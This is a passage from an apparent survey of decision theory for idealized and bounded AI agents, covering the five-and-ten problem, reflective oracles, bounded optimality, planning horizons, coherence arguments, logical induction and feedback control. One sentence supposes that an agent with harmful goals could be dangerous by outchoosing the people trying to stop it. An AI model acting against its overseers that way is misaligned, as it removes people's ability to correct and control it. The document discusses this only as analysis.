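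Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993, gave a small example of such a list for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some set round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, one of its best replies is also on the list. This works for a short list and a known game, but for richer lists, game theorists mostly proved that no solution was possible under conditions that seemed reasonable.

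### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can cause trouble even for a lone agent in a trivial world. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows the program for its world, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes, and it also knows its own program:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets $x$, and if it takes 10 it gets $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10.
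2. If a proof turns up with $x$ greater than $y$, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

The program looks safe, because taking ten dollars plainly pays more. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes five.

The explanation relies on two facts about logic. A statement "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. And by Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$ itself. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that",

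$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The agent will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of $P$ is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
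4. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning too.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes five dollars.

The agent has made no logical error. It can also prove that it would get 10 if it took 10, since both statements are true when it takes 5, but its program doesn't search for that proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take the five. An agent that tries short proofs first, and acts on any proof about both options, would take the ten. But if the world's program is replaced with a more complicated one that does the same thing, the sensible proof gets longer while the misleading one barely changes, so the agent takes the five again.

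Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take five gives taking ten a probability of zero, so calculating what would happen if it took ten requires dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result is not necessarily sensible. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may conclude that turning right is terrible, because its circuits are damaged in every case it considers where it turns right.

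Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the real consequences. This helps in many cases, but a rare random act can have different effects from the same act done regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a guard whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might hire her if she would steal only as a random experiment, but would never hire her if stealing were her policy.

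The example matters to them because nobody has a satisfactory general account of what "if I had done otherwise" means for an agent that knows its own program, not because they expect future machines to pass up ten-dollar bills. AIXI and most practical systems avoid the question by treating the action as a free input from outside the world. This approach works well for choosing between two bills, but its answers become controversial when the world contains copies of the agent or good predictions of it.

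### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to let it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Each of its hypotheses generates the entire history, including the agent's actions. To choose an action, joint AIXI predicts the observations and rewards that would follow if each possible action were the next item in the history.

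Theorists had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that in one sense it does. They considered an environment that echoes the agent's actions, returning 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But if joint AIXI takes a certain infinite sequence of actions, it never fully learns the rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of echoes falls towards zero. Joint AIXI weighs its hypotheses partly by how well they predict its own actions, so a hypothesis with the right rule can lose weight because it predicted the actions badly.

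Normalizing AIXI's probabilities is a small correction that fixes much of this. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Normalization divides each probability by their total, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever sequence of actions it is given. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

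The negative result assumes that an adversary picks a sequence of actions that no program could generate. A working joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the worst case because joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, fall outside its own list of hypotheses, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments if it followed its own policy.

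### Reflective oracles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. A hypothetical machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because it could not solve it for programs that use the machine.

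*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle, a machine that can answer questions about programs that consult it. A program may ask the oracle whether some program $M$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

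To see how this avoids contradiction, let $M$ be a program that queries the oracle about whether $M$ is more likely than not to print 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle returns yes with probability $x$, $M$ prints 1 with probability $1-x$.

- If $x$ is less than ½, $M$ is more likely than not to print 1. The oracle must then always say yes, so $x$ would be 1, which is a contradiction.
- If $x$ is more than ½, $M$ is more likely to print 0. The oracle must always say no, so $x$ would be 0, which is also a contradiction.
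- If $x$ is exactly ½, $M$ prints 1 half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

The oracle handles $M$ the same way a forecast of 50% handles the contrarian lamp. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. They also showed that agents who use it to compare their options end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. An opponent in this setup is another program in the environment, whereas game theorists usually describe the players separately from the rest of the world.

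*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied this to agents like AIXI. If the hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, they include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind and equal power, so every agent has a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, found that the earlier work had not fully solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it, and supplied the missing proof. Its list of strategies contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the list. Players who know the rules of a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the rules can also do so, but they have to explore more, by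 repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true.

These results had to avoid the earlier impossibility proofs. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. With the random amounts added, an exact tie has probability zero, so each player makes a definite choice. An opponent who could predict that choice would exploit it, so the players cannot both be rational and learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their framework does not allow payoffs to shift by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. Their proof is sound, but it depends on precision that real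 agents could only approximate.

The players must also share one oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. If their oracles correspond to different equilibria, one driver will keep left, the other will keep right, and they will crash. Wyeth and colleagues say that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of one culture or for the parts of a single mind.

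### Self-AIXI and the twin prisoner's dilemma

AIXI plans by searching through every possible future. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which instead predicts its own later actions. It keeps a weighted list of policies it might be following and updates the weights as it observes what it does. It then chooses the next action that looks best if its later behaviour follows this forecast. Each choice can improve a little on the forecast, which gradually comes to include these improvements. Game-playing programs such as MuZero do something similar when they train a network to imitate the results of their own search.

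Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions, one of which is that its list of policies includes its own. They did not construct such a list, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that another, more technical assumption can be met.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own choices. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two by making each hypothesis a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment. The agent updates on its own actions as well as on what it observes, so it can learn from its own choices about agents that resemble it, such as another AI system built from the same model.

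Their main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does, and $p_D$ the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoffs are

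$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 2p_C, \qquad EU(\text{defect}) = 3p_D + (1-p_D) = 1 + 2p_D.$$

Cooperating is better if $p_C - p_D$ is more than ½. An agent that treats its choice as unrelated to its twin's has $p_C = p_D$, so it always defects. If the agent knows that it faces an exact copy, $p_C$ is 1 and $p_D$ is 0, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

Copies can also cooperate without knowing at the start that they are copies. In another example, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as a random draw from a list. Every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, even if they both defect. If a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all the rounds so far with probability $m$, the probability of a copy is now

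$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m}.$$

In this setting $p_C - p_D$ equals the probability that the other player is a copy, so the agents start cooperating once it passes 50%. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and some made-up values of $m$:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that a random policy would have defected every time ($m$) | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
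| 1 | 60% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 24% | 51% |

These agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. If $m$ never fell below 25%, they would defect forever, so the outcome depends on what they believed at the start. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity-weighted prior favours a high $\alpha$, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity.

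Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting pattern a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its action reveals about others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They proved that their agents converge to approximately this state in repeated games if they have a grain of truth and never rule out any action completely. The agents' predictions of one another also become consistent, even though each prediction has to take the others into account.

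Many decision theorists would still defect against a twin. They argue that the agent's choice has no causal effect on the twin's, and that defecting yields one unit more whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues instead chose evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. They chose it partly because it makes cooperation possible, so the cooperation they derive does not independently support the rule. They also chose it because it fits current AI models, which learn what tends to accompany an action and cannot easily separate that from what the action causes.

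Two agents that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, they can hold any belief about this that their experience does not contradict. In more general environments, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tries one and never discovers its mistake. It is much like the agent that takes five dollars because it has proved that taking ten would pay nothing. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all agents judge untried actions by the same rule, but the rule has to come from outside the model.

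### The computation these solutions assume

The grain-of-truth problem now has solutions, but they all assume unlimited computation. The reflective oracles in these proofs are limit-computable, which means that a program can make successive guesses that converge on each right answer, but there is no general way to tell how close the latest guess is. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable, so the reflective version is an improvement, and for this reason Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

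Meulemans and colleagues also found a solution that doesn't need an oracle. Their Reflective Universal Inductor is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. They proved that it exists, but the proof doesn't provide a practical way to run it. They suggest that their agents are a useful idealization of today's large AI models, which also predict actions and observations together. The agents' guarantees don't automatically extend to those models, because the convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, and nobody has shown that a trained network has one.

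All of these agents can represent themselves and their rivals, but only because they have unlimited memory and time. There is still no comparable theory for the machine with one terabyte of memory. The models are also a poor guide to how an agent would improve itself, because an agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing from a faster processor. Wyeth and Hutter list self-improvement as an open question for reflective AIXI.

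## Rational choice with limited computation and foresight

A bounded agent has limited information, memory, computation and time, so it cannot be AIXI or any other exact maximizer. Theorists have proposed several standards of rationality that such an agent could meet. Most warnings about advanced AI describe a maximizer, so it matters how closely an agent that meets one of these standards would resemble a maximizer.

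### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that uses Shannon's exhaustive search will find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

An obvious remedy is for the program to decide how long to think about each move. More computation is worthwhile if the better decision adds more utility than the extra time takes away. For the walker with the umbrella, a perfect forecast would raise her expected utility from 5 to 7, so working one out makes sense only if the effort lowers her utility by less than two units. But estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, often more than the original decision does. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that no agent can fully account for the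 resources its own reasoning uses, because each attempt to do so uses further resources that the agent has not counted.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average utility of running program $l$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$ it may face. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. At least one of them is the best possible tournament player for that computer, though nobody knows which.

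Their worked example is a machine that sorts letters and must choose a bin for each one before the next arrives. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following ten seconds. The machine has three rules for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The slowest rule finishes in time on 30% of letters, so its average value is 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes on half of them and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the rules averages more. If the machine always had the full ten seconds, the slowest rule would be best.

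A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to contain or use a utility function. The utility function is part of the problem the designer is solving, and the best solution may be a set of quick rules. Computational limits can also change which behaviour is best. When perfect reasoners play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory have an equilibrium in which they cooperate almost all the time.

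### A price on departing from habit

Another approach keeps the maximization but charges the agent for deliberating. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, assume that an agent starts with a default policy, such as a habit, and that moving away from it is costly. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of action $x$ under the default and $P(x)$ its probability after deliberation. The agent chooses $P$ to maximize

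$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $P$ has moved from $Q$. The higher $\beta$ is, the less each unit of divergence costs. The solution is

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives the same formula from a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a price.

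Suppose the walker leaves her umbrella at home on 80% of days out of habit, although taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. Deliberation multiplies her odds of taking it by $e^{\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Chance that she takes it | Expected utility | Divergence from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 4.22 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.40 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 97% | 4.97 | 1.45 |
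| unlimited | 100% | 5.00 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 0$ she follows her habit, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she becomes an ordinary maximizer. At $\beta = 1$, always taking the umbrella would yield $5 - 1.61 = 3.39$ after the deliberation penalty, which is less than the 4.20 she gets from habit.

The logarithm in the cost comes from a model of search. The agent draws actions at random from its default policy until it accepts one, and it accepts each with probability $e^{\beta(U - U_{\max})}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the utility of the best action. Ortega and colleagues show that this procedure gives exactly the probabilities in the formula. A walker with unlimited $\beta$ accepts only the umbrella and needs five draws on average, and $\ln 5$ is the 1.61 in the last row. At $\beta = 1$ she accepts the worse action 37% of the time when she draws it, and needs about two draws. The number of draws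 depends on the share of options that are good, not on their number, so the method still works when an agent has a million options and no time to examine them all.

In this theory, the agent makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. At $\beta = 1$, if taking the umbrella were worth ten units more than leaving it, she would take it 99.98% of the time. Real limits often don't work this way. Someone offered a million dollars to name a very remote digit of π still has to guess. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge their central assumption that a single number can represent every limit on the agent.

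Developers commonly train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly and penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier version. The formula is also a fair description of what this training aims for, but that doesn't show the trained model weighs its own decisions this way.

### Planning less far ahead

An agent that learned its model of the world from limited experience has a further reason not to maximize over the distant future. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time. A plan of 6 steps then goes as predicted 74% of the time, and a plan of 20 steps only 36%. With two options at each step, there are 64 plans of 6 steps and about a million of 20. The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one ranks first because of an error in the model. This is a form of the optimizer's curse.

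Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, made this precise. They measured how far ahead an agent plans with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The planning horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and 0.99 to 100. Let $\gamma^*$ be the factor that correctly reflects what the agent is supposed to achieve. If the agent plans with a smaller factor $\gamma$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss compared with the best policy is at most

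$$\frac{\gamma^*-\gamma}{(1-\gamma^*)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are best for at least one way the world could behave.

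The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma^*$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the second term by at least 100, while four times as much data only halves it, ignoring the logarithm. The number of candidates for the best policy also grows with the horizon. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has one candidate if there are no ties, while a far-sighted agent in a world with 10 states and 2 actions usually has at least 256.

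Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random worlds of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best planning factor rose with more data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

A shorter horizon can help even if the agent has an accurate simulator. In another test, a planner had a correct model of a rover searching for valuable rocks, but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

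*HaM-World* (2026) reports similar measurements for a neural network trained to predict the motion of simulated robots. A planner used the network to compare sequences of actions, carried out the first action of the sequence it chose, observed the result, and planned again. The researchers kept the trained network fixed and changed only how many steps ahead the planner looked.

| Task | Best horizon | Change in return from 6 steps to 20 |
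|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 12 | +4.8% |
| Running | 14 | −8.8% |
| Reaching for a target | 6 | −16.3% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 6 | −85.8% |

Planning 20 steps ahead also took three to five times as long per decision. Even in the pole task, 12 steps gave a better result than 20.

Growing prediction errors probably explain much of this decline. In the spinning task, the error after 20 steps was 16 times the error after 3. But the planner compared the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, so at 20 steps it also covered a smaller share of the possible plans. The researchers varied the horizon only for their own system, which they had trained with a 6-step planner, so the best horizons for other systems may differ.

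An agent with a short planning horizon can still pursue long-term goals. HaM-World's planner adds an estimate of the value of each plan's final state, which stands in for everything that comes later. An agent can also look further ahead by taking larger steps, just as Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for much longer than its 1-hour version.

### The coherence argument

These limits lead to agents that follow habits, stop searching early and ignore distant consequences. The coherence argument is the main reason to expect advanced agents to look like maximizers anyway. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out as follows:

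1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its behaviour fits the maximization of expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than some alternative in a way it cares about, and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Their behaviour will therefore fit the maximization of expected utility.

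Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must act as an expected utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent's preferences meet certain conditions and does not address whether violating them leads to losses. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

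The weak point in representing an agent's preferences with a utility function is completeness, the assumption that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

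A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. If she accepted both trades, she would lose a dollar. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg and a dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If she knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, this policy protects her from every scheme of this kind and never makes her act against her preferences.

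This is a good reply, but she still differs from a maximizer. Whether she will trade the album for the egg depends on what she gave up to get the album. An expected-utility maximizer in Tarsney's model ranks its remaining options without regard to its past choices. Some defenders of the coherence argument say that "coherence theorem" was always just a loose name for results that link avoiding some kind of loss to some kind of consistency. On that reading, Thornley's criticism of the name matters less, but the results do not show that every agent that avoids losses maximizes expected utility.

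The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that an AI can avoid exploitation without acting like an expected-utility maximizer. Tarsney cites both critics to explain why he doubts that penalizing sure losses in training will turn agents into maximizers. Training can only penalize losses that occur during training, and few training environments contain a trader who looks for preferential gaps.

The argument's conclusion can also be too weak to be useful. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence therefore doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense. Predicting what an agent will do also requires some reason to think that its utility function is fairly simple and concerns the state of the world.

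### Inconsistencies that nobody has time to find

The exploitation schemes Thornley discusses assume that the agent knows all the trades in advance and can reason through them. He notes that when an agent lacks that knowledge or ability, a loss may be due to ignorance or poor reasoning rather than its preferences. The coherence argument therefore assumes an agent with considerable foresight, and its treatment of belief assumes logical omniscience.

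In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate this problem. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a logically omniscient agent would be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give the claim a probability of 10%. A bookmaker who has calculated it can then offer that person a bet that the bookmaker is certain to win.

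Every real agent can be exploited in this way, because there is always some mathematical fact it has not worked out. So the second step of the coherence argument, taken strictly, is false for every agent anyone could build. Checking beliefs for consistency doesn't solve the problem, because a brute-force check of 300 yes-or-no statements would cover $2^{300}$ combinations of true and false. That is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, roughly Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the observable universe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the general point that obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so nobody should expect estimates from limited computation to obey them.

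Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard called logical induction. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 10% means the agent will buy or sell the share for ten cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the agent updates its prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is "efficiently computable" if the number of steps in its calculations on day $n$ is limited by some fixed power of $n$.

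Suppose the agent keeps pricing claims of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. About a tenth of these claims are true, so a trader who sells a share in each one would make an average profit of 20 cents per share indefinitely. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so its prices for remote digits must settle near 10 cents unless it has a better way to predict them. Its price for any single statement must also converge, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

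Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. Before then they may be inconsistent, and traders can make money from the program, but only a limited total. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the theory, has more computing power available each day. *ARCHES* notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. The theory shows that good reasoning is possible without logical omniscience, but it can't be used to predict how consistent a given machine will be next year.

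### Learning whose advice to follow

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choice. For example, suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably impossible in practice. An agent that can't predict the digit should take the 0.6, and the paper's theory is meant to explain why.

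Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many simple programs, called hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent also makes its own prediction. It is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- On average, in the long run, it receives at least as much reward as it predicted.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent does, the agent has to test its advice repeatedly, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

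One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account, and adds the reward received. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends betting on a digit of π and predicts a reward of 0.7. If the actual reward averages 0.5, the hypothesis loses an average of 0.2 each time it wins the auction, and its balance is soon too low to bid 0.7. A hypothesis that recommends an option with a guaranteed reward of 0.6, and predicts 0.6, always breaks even, so it ends up making most of the decisions. Each account also receives a small regular allowance, so every hypothesis eventually gets another chance.

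If some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily recognize this, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that much. No scheme can therefore keep taking money from an agent that could decline to take part. The agent also learns to value unpredictable bets at their average payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues say that the agent maximizes expected utility when that is feasible, but that its method is not based on doing so.

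The theory also covers decisions that depend on predictions of the agent. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards would face the same contradiction as a predictor of the contrarian lamp. The auction agent gets 0 whenever it chooses the second option, so it learns to choose the first.

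These guarantees apply only in the long run, and only to the reward from the current decision, ignoring later ones. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle into many different patterns, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so knowing that both are rational isn't enough to predict what they will do. Oesterheld and colleagues also say that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on any problem it might face.

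### How much maximizing to expect

An agent's protection from exploitation depends on how its computing power compares with the exploiter's. A logical inductor is safe in the long run only from traders with limited computation, and a more powerful trader might profit from it indefinitely. An AI that reasons much better than people could therefore have many inconsistencies that no person can find or exploit. People might mistake it for a perfect maximizer, though a stronger machine could detect the inconsistencies. This conclusion extrapolates from results about the very long run, so it is plausible but unproved.

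The resemblance should be closest for decisions that recur often and give quick, clear feedback, such as routing parcels or trading shares. Neither theory guarantees a good result the first time an agent faces a new kind of problem. The auction agent has to test tempting advice repeatedly, which is impossible if the first test is irreversible. An AI might still handle such a choice well by generalizing from similar cases, but rationality alone does not ensure this, so developers would need evidence about that particular system.

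Even on familiar tasks, current planners are far from exact maximizers. *HaM-World* tests its system on 64 possible action sequences in each of 600 situations, running every sequence in the simulator to find the best one. The system ranked the best sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for another learned model, TD-MPC2, and less than 2% for a random guess. It still chose well enough to earn more reward than TD-MPC2. An agent with harmful goals could be dangerous at a similar level of accuracy, since it would only need to choose better than the people trying to stop it.

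## Control through feedback instead of long-range prediction

An agent that cannot predict a system may still be able to steer it. A cyclist cannot predict which way her bicycle will wobble a minute from now, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it starts. Engineers call this feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting its deviation from the desired state. In open-loop control, the agent fixes its actions in advance and carries them out without checking the results. The prediction horizon therefore limits feedback control much less severely than it limits open-loop plans.

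### A quantity that doubles

Suppose a quantity $x$ should stay at zero, but any deviation doubles at each step, and a disturbance $z$ of up to 1 mm pushes it up or down. A controller can subtract a correction $u$:

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n + z_n - u_n.$$

With no correction, an error of 1 mm grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, to roughly a kilometre. If the controller measures $x$ at each step and sets $u_n = 2x_n$, the doubled error cancels and only the latest disturbance remains, so the error never exceeds 1 mm, however long the process runs. Even if each measurement is off by up to 1 mm, the error stays within 3 mm, because the controller removes old errors before they can compound.

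An omniscient maximizer would know every disturbance beforehand, so it could plan all its corrections at the start and hold $x$ at exactly zero. Its error would be 1 mm smaller than the feedback controller's.

The controller does have to act often. If it corrects only every $k$ steps, the error can reach $2^k - 1$ mm in between.

| Steps between corrections | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm |
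| 2 | 3 mm |
| 5 | 31 mm |
| 10 | 1.02 m |
| 20 | 1.05 km |

Delay has the same effect. A controller that acts on a measurement four steps old has to predict the intervening steps, and even a perfect prediction from that measurement leaves out later disturbances, which can add up to 31 mm. So feedback still requires prediction, but only over the time the controller takes to respond. If a system can be predicted only one second ahead, a controller that responds within a millisecond can control it easily, but one that takes a minute cannot.

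### The data-rate theorem

The controller also needs enough information. Suppose it knows that $x$ lies within $C$ of zero, and a sensor sends it one of $M$ messages each step to identify which of $M$ equal parts of that range contains $x$. If the controller bases its correction on the middle of that part, its error is at most $C/M$. The next step doubles this error and adds the disturbance, so $x$ then lies within $2C/M + 1$ of zero.

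With two possible messages per step, or one bit, the range grows by 1 mm per step without limit. With three it settles at 3 mm, and with four at 2 mm. One bit per step is the exact threshold for a quantity that doubles, so the controller needs slightly more than one bit to keep the range bounded.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that if errors grow by a factor $a$ per step, the smallest sufficient number of distinct messages is the whole-number part of $a$, plus one. One bit is therefore enough for any growth factor below 2. The result holds even if the disturbances have no maximum size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. A huge disturbance could push $x$ outside the range the controller has assumed, so the controller regularly uses a message to check whether $x is still inside. If it isn't, the controller searches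 ever larger ranges until it finds $x$, then narrows the range again.

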